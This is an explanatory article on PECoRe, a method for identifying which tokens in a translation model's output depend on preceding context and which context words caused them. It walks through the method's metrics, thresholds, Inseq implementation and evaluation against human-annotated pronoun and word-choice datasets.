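# PECoRe: measuring how language models rely on context

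## What PECoRe measures and why it was needed

PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance) is a method for finding which words in a language model's output depended on earlier text, and which parts of that text they depended on. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) and tested it on translation, where a single word can show whether the model used the earlier text.

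The English question "Are they at the hotel?" has more than one French translation. French uses *elles* for a group that is entirely feminine and *ils* for any other group, so a translator who sees only the question has to guess. If the previous sentence mentioned someone's sisters, the translator would know to write "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" Objects raise the same problem, because every French noun has a gender.

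A translation model reads and produces text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the English sentence and the French written so far, and a decoding rule picks the next token, often the most probable one. In Sarti and colleagues' example, the model writes "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" when given only the question and "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" when also given the preceding sentences.

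Those preceding sentences are the context, the text that the model receives besides the current input. In translation, the context can include both the earlier English sentences and their French versions. The French versions matter here because the French noun carries the gender. Context-aware machine translation gives the model this context, most simply by joining the earlier sentences to the current one. Researchers first did this with purpose-built translation models. More recently, they have turned to large language models, according to *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026).

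A model given context may not use it, and the usual quality scores are poor at detecting whether it does. Only a few tokens in a sentence need context, and BLEU, which counts overlaps with a reference translation, barely changes when one pronoun is wrong. Even a correct pronoun is weak evidence that the model used the context. Sarti and colleagues found many translations that were correct with or without the context, because the right answer happened to match the model's defaults, such as masculine forms.

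### Attribution, plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers use feature attribution to score how much each input token influenced a model's prediction. In a guest lecture, Sarti (2026) gave the example of "welcome back, ladies and", after which a model predicts "gentlemen". Removing "ladies" makes the probability of "gentlemen" fall sharply, and the size of the drop is the score for "ladies".

This procedure, called occlusion, requires a replacement for "ladies". An unrealistic replacement can make the model behave in ways it never would on ordinary text, and the score then describes that behaviour. Averaging over many random replacements helps but soon takes a lot of computation. A common alternative uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the probability of "gentlemen" is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each input token. Neither technique rests on an agreed definition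 of influence. Sarti told the class that the notion of relevance is deliberately vague because it is so hard to formalise.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate two standards for judging explanations such as attribution scores. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Researchers usually test the plausibility of attribution scores by asking people to mark the words they consider relevant, then checking whether the high scores fall on the same words.

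An explanation can do well on one standard and badly on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. This is most dangerous when someone acts on the explanation as an account of the model's reasoning, as in their example of a judge who reads one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

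Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not help, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly important words and checking whether the prediction changes. These tests make different assumptions and can give conflicting results. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

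Plausibility is easier to measure, and a low score can be informative. Suppose a model writes *elles* correctly, but the attribution scores point to a comma and an unrelated verb. Either the attribution method has failed or the model has relied on cues that will fail on other inputs, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Sarti and colleagues value plausibility because of the second possibility, since implausible explanations often accompany biased predictions and failures on new data.

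The human explanations used for comparison can vary too. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object that a single reference explanation treats one person's reasons as the standard when several may be valid. They are discussing explanations that models write in prose, and their example is hate speech, where annotators' values differ. Pronouns leave less room for opinion, but the translation research below shows that even professionals disagree about which words resolved the ambiguity.

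### The usual test and its limits

Researchers developed plausibility tests for classifiers, which make only one prediction per input to explain. A model that generates text makes a new prediction for every token, and many of those tokens have no interesting explanation in the context. Near-synonyms such as "PC" and "computer" can fit the same position, and the chosen word has to suit the grammar, topic and meaning. Researchers mostly avoided these difficulties by testing one word they had picked beforehand.

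Sarti and colleagues illustrate the practice with a sentence adapted from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs for testing grammar: "A report about the Impressionists has/have won the writing competition." The verb must agree with "report", although the plural "Impressionists" comes right before it. The researcher gives the model the words up to "Impressionists", picks "has" as the prediction to explain, and computes an attribution score for every earlier token. If "report" gets the highest score, the explanation counts as plausible.

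Sarti and colleagues raise two objections. The pair *report*–*has* was chosen for grammatical reasons alone, so the test ignores every other dependency in the sentence. For instance, "report" may well have helped the model to predict "writing" later on, but the test doesn't check for this. This matters little for a single sentence, but across a whole research programme it means that tests confirm or refute what linguists already suspected and reveal little else.

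The other objection is that the marking scheme can count a reasonable answer as an error. A model might give its highest score to the article "A", which can only introduce a singular noun and may occur alongside "has" in the training data more often than "report" does. The test would still record an error, because the researcher had decided that "report" was the answer.

### Earlier research on context in translation

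Before PECoRe, research on context in translation had split into two lines. In one, researchers studied which context words a model uses. The fullest study of this kind was *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (2021), in which Yin, Fernandes and colleagues began by finding out which words people use. They hired 20 professional translators, showed them English sentences with two candidate French translations that differed in one ambiguous word, and asked them to choose one and highlight the words that decided it. This produced about 14,000 annotated pronoun examples.

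The translators chose the right pronoun 78.4% of the time with no preceding sentences, 93.0% with one preceding French sentence, and 95.9% with five preceding sentences in both languages. They agreed less well on which words supported their choice. The average overlap between two translators' highlighted words was 0.52, where 1 means identical selections, and Yin and colleagues considered this high for the task. A model's explanation could therefore differ considerably from one translator's highlights and still resemble another's.

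Yin and colleagues then compared the highlights with the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on every other token. In the encoder, which reads the English, the best-matching set of weights placed 0.61 of its total on words that translators had highlighted, against 0.04 for weights spread evenly. In the decoder, which writes the French, the best figures were 0.13 and 0.10. The translators had relied mainly on the French side of the context, where the model's attention matched their highlights worst.

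In one of the paper's examples, a model translates "Have we got her report? Yes, it's in the infirmary already" into French. The French word for "report" is *rapport*, a masculine noun, so "it" should be *il*, but the model wrote *elle*.

A further experiment did not depend on attention. Yin and colleagues hid parts of the context and measured how often the model still preferred the correct translation to the incorrect one:

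| What they hid | Standard context-aware model | Model trained to attend to the highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| The words translators highlighted | 75.1% | 55.0% |
| Random context words, about one in ten | 76.0% | 80.4% |
| All context | 65.3% | 68.7% |

Hiding the words that translators had highlighted hurt the standard model barely more than hiding random ones. The model benefited somewhat from the context, but not mainly from the words that people would use. The last column shows results for a version that Yin and colleagues had trained to attend to the highlighted words, and that version came to depend on them.

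This experiment is stronger evidence than the attention figures, because a large attention weight need not mean a large effect on the output. Maka and colleagues found the same gap in language models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Across 50 translation phenomena, how much attention a head gave on average to a relevant pair of words did not necessarily track the model's performance.

The other line of research asked which output words the context changes. Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich, in *Contrastive Conditioning for Assessing Disambiguation in MT* (2021), compared the probabilities that a model assigns under contrasting inputs, and used the differences to detect gender bias. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Translation Require Context?*, applied a comparison of this kind to every word of a translation. Their measure, pointwise cross-mutual information or P-CXMI, is the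 logarithm of a ratio:

$$\text{P-CXMI}(i) = \log \frac{q(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, x,\, C)}{q(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, x)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the word in question, $y_{<i}$ the translation up to that point, $x$ the source sentence, $C$ the context and $q$ the probability the model assigns. If context raises the probability of *elles* from 0.2 to 0.8, the ratio is 4 and the score is about 1.4. The score is zero if context doesn't change a word's probability and negative if context lowers it. Fernandes and colleagues computed both probabilities with a single model, trained on inputs with zero to three context sentences, so that a difference would reflect the context and not a difference between models.

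They computed the scores on transcripts of TED talks in 14 language pairs, all with English as the source, and then looked for patterns among the highest-scoring words. These included pronouns, as expected, along with levels of formality, the consistent translation of repeated terms, and words that English omits but the other language has to state. They also included verb forms, which to their knowledge no earlier study of context had addressed. English has one past-tense form where Spanish has six, and the right choice often depends on the surrounding text. The method found verb forms without anyone specifying them in advance, although people still had to interpret the list.

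P-CXMI locates the affected word but not the part of the context that affected it. Yin and colleagues' comparison examines the context in detail, but only for pronouns that someone has already singled out. PECoRe combines the two tasks. It first selects the context-sensitive tokens, those whose prediction changes markedly when the context is removed, and then traces each one to its contextual cues, the context tokens that helped to cause it. The output is a list of cue-target pairs, such as the French word for "sisters" together with *elles*.

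PECoRe uses the model's own probabilities to choose which words to explain, which answers the objection about unexamined dependencies. The objection about the article "A" still partly applies, because when researchers score PECoRe against human annotations, a reasonable cue that no annotator marked counts as a mistake.

### Authors and the Groningen thesis

Gabriele Sarti, Malvina Nissim and Arianna Bisazza of the University of Groningen worked on PECoRe with Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg University. They presented the PECoRe paper as a poster at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

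The method then became part of Sarti's doctoral thesis, *From Insights to Impact* (2025). Sarti's three co-authors supervised the thesis, and Groningen awarded the degree on 11 December 2025. Sarti (2026) later explained that the thesis was motivated by how research into the internals of language models has produced many insights but few benefits for people who use translation systems. The first part, on context, begins with Inseq, a software toolkit for feature attribution, continues with PECoRe, and ends with MIRAGE, which adapts PECoRe to supply source citations for answers based on retrieved documents. The remaining parts cover control over translation style and studies with professional translators. In April 2026 the European Association for Machine Translation chose the thesis from four candidates for its best thesis award.

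## Running the two steps: finding context-sensitive words and their cues

Sarti and colleagues call PECoRe's two steps context-sensitive token identification (CTI) and contextual cues imputation (CCI). For "Are they at the hotel?", preceded by a sentence about someone's sisters, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model translates the question with the context and writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?"
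2. The model scores the same French text without the context. This is forced decoding: the model computes its probabilities at each position as usual, but the next token always comes from the fixed text.
3. A metric compares the two probability distributions at each token.
4. A selector, usually a threshold, picks the tokens with high scores. Suppose it picks only *elles*.
5. The model continues from "Sont-" without the context and writes *ils*.
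6. An attribution method scores every context token by its influence on the difference between the two predictions.
7. A second selector picks the context tokens with the highest scores, and each one forms a cue-target pair with *elles*.

CTI ends at step 4. The remaining steps make up CCI, which PECoRe repeats for every token that CTI selected. A token can have several cues, so if both "sisters" and its French translation *sœurs* score highly, PECoRe returns two pairs. The French context is the model's translation of the earlier English sentences, and the run without context leaves out both the English and the French context.

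### Why the output stays fixed

If the model generated freely without context, it would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", with the pronoun first. Comparing the two translations position by position would then pair "Sont" with "Ils" and "elles" with "sont". Each later token would also follow different French words, so a change in its probability could come from those words rather than from the context. With forced decoding, the question and the French prefix are the same in both runs, and only the context differs.

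Sarti and colleagues chose not to use human reference translations as the fixed text because these may contain wording that the model would rarely produce, and its probabilities on such text may not reflect its normal behaviour. The model must also work normally on a single sentence, or the run without context will be just as misleading. They therefore trained their translation models on inputs with zero to four context sentences.

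Fixing the prefix limits what CTI can find. In "elles sont arrivées" ("they have arrived"), the participle takes a feminine ending to agree with the pronoun. Once *elles* is in the prefix, the model can predict that ending without the context, so the participle should get a low score even though the context determined its gender too. CTI therefore tends to find the first token that depends on the context and miss later tokens that follow from it.

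### Measuring the change at each token

Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the token after "Sont-":

| Next token | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| *elles* | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| *ils* | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| any other | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Let $P_{\text{ctx}}$ and $P_{\text{no-ctx}}$ be the two distributions, and $\hat{y}_i$ the token that the model wrote at position $i$, here *elles*. Let $p$ be that token's probability with context and $p_0$ its probability without. The simplest metric is the difference between them:

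$$P_{\text{diff}}(\hat{y}_i) = p - p_0 = 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$$

The likelihood ratio, which comes from Vamvas and Sennrich's work, is the with-context probability as a share of the two probabilities added together:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{p}{p + p_0} = \frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.86$$

A likelihood ratio score of 0.5 means the context made no difference. P-CXMI, the measure that Fernandes and colleagues used, is the logarithm of the token's probability with context divided by its probability without context, here $\ln(0.6/0.1) \approx 1.79$. It ranks tokens in the same order as the likelihood ratio because both depend only on how many times more likely the context made the token. Both metrics therefore give the same score to a rise from 0.001 to 0.006 as to a rise from 0.1 to 0.6, although the probability differences are 0.005 and 0.5.

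The sign of P-CXMI needs care. In this notation, the formula that Sarti and colleagues print is

$$\text{P-CXMI} = -\log \frac{p}{p_0}$$

which gives −1.79 in this example, whereas Fernandes and colleagues' definition gives +1.79. Anyone who applied the printed formula and kept the highest scores would select the tokens that context had made *less* likely. The code of Inseq, the attribution toolkit, also has the minus sign. It divides the probability under an "original" input by the probability under a "contrast" input and takes the logarithm to base 2. The score for *elles* is then −2.58 if the original is the version with context, and +2.58 if it is the version without.

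The remaining probability-based metric, KL divergence, covers the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{ctx}} \,\|\, P_{\text{no-ctx}}) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} P_{\text{ctx}}(v) \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}$$

In the example this is $0.6 \ln 6 + 0.3 \ln 0.375 + 0.1 \ln 1$, or about 0.78 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.61, so the order matters here too.

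KL divergence can detect changes that the other metrics miss. If the context left the probability of *elles* at 0.6 but moved probability from other words to *ils*, the probability difference would be zero, but the KL divergence would be positive. KL divergence is never negative, so a high score does not show whether the context made the chosen token more or less likely. Sarti and colleagues used it for their later analyses because it was the best CTI metric in their tests.

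They also tried a metric based on gradients, relative context saliency. The length of the gradient for each input token, written $\|\nabla\|$, serves as that token's score. Relative context saliency is the context's share of the total over all input tokens $X$:

$$\nabla_{\text{ctx}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} \|\nabla_c\, P_{\text{diff}}(\hat{y}_i)\|}{\sum_{t \in X} \|\nabla_t\, P_{\text{diff}}(\hat{y}_i)\|}$$

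A value of 0.25 means that a quarter of the measured sensitivity is to the context tokens. The value can be high even if the two distributions are identical, because it measures how sensitive the prediction is to the context tokens, not how much adding them changed the prediction.

### Choosing a threshold

A selector turns these scores into a yes-or-no label for each token. Sarti and colleagues select the tokens whose scores exceed the example's mean by a set number of standard deviations. They used one standard deviation in their tests against human annotations, where they called the rule naive, and two on unannotated text to focus on the most salient tokens.

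Such a threshold is relative to the other scores in the sentence, so it can select a token that the context hardly affected. Suppose nine tokens in a sentence have a KL divergence of 0.001 and the tenth has 0.01. The tenth is three standard deviations above the mean, so either version of the rule selects it, even though its score is also very low. Multiplying every score by 100 would not change the selection. The labels therefore identify the tokens in a sentence that were most sensitive to context, but the raw scores are needed to tell whether any of them was very sensitive.

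The rule can also miss tokens when many are sensitive. If half the tokens score 1 and the other half 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and no token exceeds the threshold of 1.

Short texts cause a further problem. Among $n$ scores, the highest can be at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the mean, a limit reached when all the others are equal. For five scores the limit is two, so a rule that requires *more* than two standard deviations cannot select anything from five tokens or fewer. Such a rule would miss many short replies in dialogue, however strongly they depended on the previous line.

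The same problems affect how CCI chooses cues. The attribution method scores every input token, including those in the current sentence and the French prefix, but the selector receives only the context tokens' scores. It can therefore select a context token that stands out from the rest of the context, even if the current sentence influenced the prediction far more.

### Tracing a token to its cues

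CCI builds on contrastive attribution, which Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig introduced in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). It explains why a model predicted one token rather than a particular alternative, whereas ordinary attribution explains only why the model predicted the token. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", followed by "barking". Contrasting "barking" with "crying" brings out the role of "dog", because both words fit the grammar and so grammar cannot explain the choice.

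In PECoRe, the contrast is between the predictions with and without context. Sarti and colleagues score each context token $c$ by the length of a gradient:

$$a_c = \left\| \nabla_c\, f_{\text{TGT}}(P_{\text{ctx}}^t, P_{\text{no-ctx}}^t) \right\|$$

Here $t$ is the position of the selected token, and $f_{\text{TGT}}$ is the attribution target, the quantity whose sensitivity the gradient measures. PECoRe was tested with two targets, the probability difference and the KL divergence. Because a length is never negative, the score shows how strongly a context token affects the target but not in which direction. A word that pushed the model towards *ils* could score as highly as one that pushed it towards *elles*.

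The PECoRe paper compares these gradient scores with attention weights. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and one method averages them over all heads and layers. Another uses the single head that best matches the human annotations in a given dataset. This shows the best result a single head could give, but it isn't usable in practice because finding that head requires the annotations.

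Attention weights also can't reflect the contrast, because they come from the model's internal processing and are the same whether the question is "why *elles*?" or "why *elles* and not *ils*?" Sarti and colleagues therefore used only the run with context for these methods.

### What the contrast contributes

The probability-difference target is less contrastive than it looks. The context tokens are not part of the input in the run without context, so changing them cannot affect $P_{\text{no-ctx}}$, and its gradient with respect to them is zero:

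$$\nabla_c \left[ P_{\text{ctx}}(\hat{y}_t) - P_{\text{no-ctx}}(\hat{y}_t) \right] = \nabla_c\, P_{\text{ctx}}(\hat{y}_t)$$

Each context token gets the same score that it would get from ordinary attribution of *elles*. Replacing *elles* with *ils* in the second term would not change these scores, because that probability does not depend on the context tokens either.

The KL target does retain a contrast. Differentiating it gives

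$$\nabla_c\, D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)} \; \nabla_c\, P_{\text{ctx}}(v)$$

The run without context now gives a weight for each word in the vocabulary. In the example, the weight is 1.79 for *elles*, −0.98 for *ils* and zero for every other word. A context token scores highly if changing it would shift probability between the two pronouns.

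MIRAGE, the later adaptation for source citations, obtains a contrast more directly by comparing the token the model wrote with the one it would have written without context, scoring both *with* the context. For *elles* and *ils* the difference is 0.6 − 0.3, and both terms depend on the context tokens. But if the model would have written the same token without context, the two terms cancel and every context token scores zero. PECoRe's original targets generally avoid these zero scores because, as Sarti and colleagues point out, a token's probability usually differs with and without context even when the model's choice does not.

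According to Inseq's *Step Functions*, the library's probability-difference function can compare two tokens in the same context or one token under two different inputs. It compares two tokens if the user supplies only an alternative token. Users need to know which comparison they have requested, because only the difference between two tokens cancels when the tokens match. Using KL divergence as an attribution target in Inseq requires an extra option and comes with a warning that the results may be unexpected.

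### Software and an example

In the PECoRe code repository, Sarti and colleagues recommend using Inseq's *attribute-context* command instead of the original scripts because it is more robust and general. The command runs both steps on translation models and on models that continue a text. By default, Inseq uses KL divergence for CTI, the gradient of the token's plain probability for CCI, and a threshold of one standard deviation for both. Because of the zero gradient described above, the default CCI target should rank context tokens in the same order as the paper's probability difference.

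Users can change any of these settings or cap the number of tokens that each step selects. They can also choose the alternative token by hand or write the context-free version of the prompt themselves. Writing that version by hand is useful for chatbots, where retrieved documents often sit in the middle of a longer prompt and only the documents should be removed.

The release notes for Inseq v0.6.0, the version that added the command, show it on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. The context is "George was sick yesterday." and the current text is "His colleagues asked him to come", which GPT-2 continues with "to the hospital". CTI selects "hospital", with a KL divergence of 0.548 against a threshold of 0.428, and CCI traces it to "sick", with a score of 0.516 against a threshold of 0.460. The context has four words and a full stop, so if each is one token, a threshold of two standard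 deviations could not have selected any cue.

The repository's example is a translation into French. The context describes stealing a cow, "a beautiful animal", and keeping it in a stable, and the current sentence is "Sadly, we could not foresee it would disappear." A small translation model that receives only English context translates "it" as *il*, the masculine pronoun. CTI selects *il* because its KL divergence of 0.412 exceeds the threshold of 0.14. CCI selects "cow" (1.524) and "animal" (1.472), which both exceed its threshold of 0.71.

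The model writes the same translation without the context, so comparing the two outputs would have found no difference, but PECoRe detects that the probabilities behind *il* changed. The cues' nonzero scores also show that this run did not use a contrast like MIRAGE's, which would have been zero for two identical tokens.

Sarti and colleagues describe both cues as correct, but the French nouns differ in gender. *Animal* is masculine and supports *il*, whereas *vache* ("cow") is feminine and would call for *elle*. Neither the KL divergence nor the gradient length shows whether a cue made the chosen pronoun more or less likely, so "cow" may have scored highly because it made *il* less likely.

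mBART-50, a multilingual translation model without special training on context, wrote *elle* when given the same text. However, CTI selected only the *n'* of *n'avons* ("have not"), with a score of 3.505 against a threshold of 1.08. The model used a straight apostrophe without context but switched to a curved one to match the earlier French sentences. Most of the cues were earlier French tokens with curved apostrophes.

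That one score probably also set the threshold. In a sentence of 16 tokens, a single score of 3.505 would put the threshold at about 1.07 even if every other token scored zero. CTI would have selected the pronoun *elle* only if the effect of the context on it exceeded that threshold.

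## How well the results match human annotations

To compare PECoRe with human judgement, Sarti and colleagues needed translations in which people had marked both the context-sensitive words and their cues. They knew of only one such dataset, SCAT, for which Yin and colleagues had collected translators' highlights. Sarti's team cleaned part of SCAT and added annotations to a second dataset, DiscEval-MT.

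### The test sentences

SCAT takes its dialogue from film and television subtitles, and its test set has 1,000 examples. An automatic search for "it" and "they" marked the context-sensitive pronouns, but it sometimes marked an unrelated word such as "hit". Another 38 examples had malformed tags. Others had the cue in the same sentence as the pronoun, which made them useless for testing context. Sarti and colleagues kept examples with a cue in an earlier sentence, checked them by hand and ended up with 250, which they call SCAT+.

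In one example, a speaker says "I loathe that song" and later "It haunts me", and someone asks "How does it haunt you?" In the French context, "song" is *chanson*, a feminine noun, so "it" in the question becomes *elle*. The model could get the gender from *chanson*, from *cette* (the feminine "that" before it), or from the *elle* in the previous line. If annotators had marked only the noun and the pronoun, a high score for *cette* would count as an error.

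Sarti and colleagues used 400 handcrafted English–French examples from DiscEval-MT, which Rachel Bawden and colleagues published in 2018. Some test pronouns and others test word choice. For example, the "bow" in "Hand me that bow" should become *arc* after a question about shooting and *ruban* after one about gift wrapping. The examples come in pairs that differ in the critical word, so a program could mark the context-sensitive tokens. Two annotators then marked the cues separately, and their choices overlapped on 97% of the pronoun examples and 90% of the word-choice examples. Sarti and colleagues attribute this high agreement to the simplicity of the sentences.

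The context-sensitive labels are on the reference translations, but PECoRe analyses the model's own translations. Sarti and colleagues therefore used word-alignment software to move each label to the matching word in the model's translation, which they acknowledge doesn't always work. For example, if the software puts the label on a neighbouring verb and CTI correctly selects the pronoun, the test counts two errors, a missed token and a wrongly selected one.

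Even a correctly placed label marks a word that should depend on the context, while CTI looks for words that actually depended on it when the model generated them. If a model would produce *il* even without the context, CTI should give *il* a low score, but the test will count this as a miss.

### How often the models used the context

Sarti and colleagues tested two sizes of the English-to-French OpusMT model, and mBART-50, which translates English into 50 languages. They fine-tuned each model on 242,000 English–French examples from IWSLT 2017, a collection of TED talks, and then on 11,000 examples from SCAT's training set. The second round trained the models on the same kind of pronoun that SCAT+ tests.

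They counted a translation as correct if it contained the annotated word. For OpusMT Large, the results were:

| Test set | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning, but only with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAT+ | 16% | 83% | 58% |
| DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 41% | 68% | 31% |
| DiscEval-MT, word choice | 31% | 38% | 10% |

The rise from 16% to 83% overstates how much the model learned about context. Guessing between *il* and *elle* would normally score above 16%, so the original model probably often used other words, such as *ce* or *cela*. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how the subtitles usually translate "it". After fine-tuning, a quarter of the SCAT+ translations were correct both with and without context.

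The last column matters most for PECoRe because it counts the translations in which the context clearly changed the outcome. For word choice, this group contains at most 40 translations, and about 20 if the 400 DiscEval-MT examples divide equally between pronouns and word choice, so a few sentences could change any result. The mBART-50 figures are less reliable because the paper gives the model's accuracy on SCAT+ before fine-tuning as 26% in one table and 52% in another.

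### Scoring the agreement

The main score is based on precision, the share of selected tokens that annotators had marked, and recall, the share of marked tokens that the method selected. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a translation has ten tokens, one of them marked, and CTI selects the marked token and one other. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Macro F1 averages this F1 with the F1 for the unmarked tokens, which is 0.94, to give 0.80. If CTI had selected nothing, macro F1 would still be 0.47, because nine of the ten tokens would have the right label. A score near 0.5 can therefore mean that the method selected no tokens.

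Macro F1 depends on the selector's threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids this because the curve covers precision and recall at every threshold. If a sentence has one marked token, the area is 1 when that token has the highest score, and the usual calculation gives 0.5 when it has the second highest.

Sarti and colleagues call macro F1 a lower bound on plausibility, because a better threshold might raise it, and AUPRC an upper bound, because it works as if the best threshold were known. Macro F1 can still be higher than AUPRC. For example, when the only marked token ranks second, AUPRC is 0.5, but a threshold that selects the top two tokens can give a macro F1 of 0.80.

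### Finding the context-sensitive tokens

Sarti and colleagues plotted the agreement scores without giving exact values, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the gaps between them. They calculated macro F1 for each sentence and included a baseline that picked tokens at random, as often as marked tokens occur in each dataset.

KL divergence matched or beat the likelihood ratio and P-CXMI, which use only the probability of the generated token, so changes in the probabilities of other tokens seem to help detect context sensitivity. Because the likelihood ratio and P-CXMI rank tokens identically, any difference between their macro F1 scores must come from the threshold.

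Both metrics agreed well with the annotations on translations that were correct only with context. They did worse on the full datasets, especially for word choice, which the fine-tuning data covered less. Even a perfect method should show some of this decline, because the full datasets include marked words that the context did not affect.

Relative context saliency, which measures the context's share of the total gradient, matched human annotations poorly. Sarti and colleagues concluded that a token's overall reliance on context does not reliably indicate whether the context changed its prediction.

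On manual inspection, some of the apparent errors turned out to be real dependencies that nobody had annotated. In one example, a speaker talks about a demon and says "And it's powerless without you." French has a formal and an informal "you", and the earlier lines use the formal *vous*, so the model wrote *vous* again. CTI selected this word, but it was counted as a false positive because the SCAT+ labels cover only the gender of "it" and "they". The same thing happened with the informal *toi* and the formal possessive *votre*.

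These cases support the argument for using the model's probabilities to choose which words to explain, since a test restricted to gendered pronouns would have missed them. Sarti and colleagues infer that their CTI scores underestimate the method. They give four examples but don't report how many such cases there are, so the size of the underestimate is unknown.

### Finding the cues

Sarti and colleagues first tested CCI separately by giving it the tokens that annotators had marked as context-sensitive, as in a conventional plausibility test. They then ran an end-to-end evaluation, in which they gave CCI the tokens that CTI had selected using KL divergence.

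The gradient methods were the most robust, whether the attribution target was the KL divergence or the probability difference. Since the probability-difference target gives the same scores as ordinary attribution, the results offer little evidence that contrasting the two predictions improves the choice of cues. Agreement varied widely between sentences for every method, so a method with a good median score may still do poorly on a particular translation.

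Every method found the cues more easily in models that received only the English context than in models that also received the French. Sarti and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models have trouble using long contexts. CCI also had fewer tokens to choose from in the English-only models, which makes the task easier regardless of how the model works.

The two kinds of model also differed in their training. The settings in the PECoRe code repository and the names of the released models indicate that the English-only models were trained with a tenth of the context words randomly removed, while the others were trained on the full context. This may have changed how much the models relied on each part of the context, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the French text.

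Models that were easier to explain did not use context better. On SCAT+, the English-only version of OpusMT Large got 83% of translations right, but only 41% were correct because of the context, compared with 58% for the version that had both languages.

Scores fell in the end-to-end evaluation, and they fell more for SCAT+ and the DiscEval-MT pronouns, which resemble the fine-tuning data, than for word choice. Sarti and colleagues take this as a sign that conventional tests overestimate plausibility on familiar material. But the labels could explain part of the fall. When CTI selects *vous*, CCI searches for the context that led the model to use formal address, while the annotators marked only words that reveal gender.

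The score of the best single attention head fell the most. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a head chosen for its match with the annotations may not generalise to other kinds of dependency. For example, a head that links pronouns to nouns would not necessarily link *vous* to an earlier *vous*.

### Why low agreement is ambiguous

A low CCI score may mean that the model used the wrong cues or that the attribution method misdescribed it, and it is impossible to tell which from the annotations. This also makes it hard to rank attribution methods. If a model relies on the wrong words, an accurate method will score badly, and a less accurate one may score well by pointing to the words people expect. Treating the highest-scoring method as the most accurate therefore assumes that the model uses roughly the same cues as people. Yin and colleagues' masking experiment gives reason to doubt this, since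 hiding the translators' cues hurt a standard model barely more than hiding random words. Sarti and colleagues' models had extra training on SCAT, which may have led them to use cues more like those people use, but no comparable masking test accompanies the agreement scores.

Changing the model's internal behaviour gives more direct evidence. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) describes altering how strongly attention heads connect a pronoun to relevant words and measuring the effect on accuracy. Maka and colleagues extended this approach to language models. In EuroLLM 1.7B, one head attended strongly from ambiguous words in the translation to the cues in the translated context. They set this attention to values from 1% to 99% and found no statistically significant change in accuracy.

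The head therefore attended to the right words, but the model did not depend on it. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads perform the same function. An explanation based on this head would have agreed with human annotators while describing a part of the model that made no measurable difference, so high agreement can also be misleading.

Maka and colleagues' results also suggest caution about gradients. As they raised an attention head's attention to a word, the average gradient over the dataset changed steadily, but the gradient for a single example could switch between positive and negative. A gradient that changes sign passes through zero, so an influential word could get a very low score in a particular sentence. PECoRe could have the same problem because it explains one sentence at a time. Their experiment does not establish that it does, however, because they took gradients with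 respect to attention weights, while PECoRe takes them with respect to the input tokens.

### Other tests of context use and attribution

Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, measured context use without asking a method to select words. They compared translations made with the correct context and with random tokens in its place. They also took the human-marked cues in SCAT as given and calculated what share of the total attribution went to them, using a method called ALTI+ that follows information through the model's layers. Their English–French results were:

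| Model | Attribution to marked cues | Attribution to all context | Pronoun accuracy without and with context | BLEU with random and correct context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single sentences | 1.25% | 87.12% | 76%, 81% | 5.6, 9.4 |
| One encoder for context and current sentence | 1.03% | 74.23% | 76%, 85% | 27.9, 35.6 |
| Separate encoders for context | 0.53% | 2.49% | 76%, 75% | 36.9, 36.9 |

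The model trained on single sentences had the largest share of attribution on the context and by far the worst translations, because it had never learned to handle several sentences at once. This agrees with the poor performance of context saliency in the PECoRe tests. The model with separate encoders had the highest BLEU score, but replacing its context with random tokens did not change the score.

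The result also depends on the denominator. About 21% of the separate-encoder model's attribution to context went to the marked cues, compared with 1.4% for the single-encoder model. CCI's selector compares context tokens only with one another, so this kind of test could make the separate-encoder model look more human-like even though the context did not improve its pronouns.

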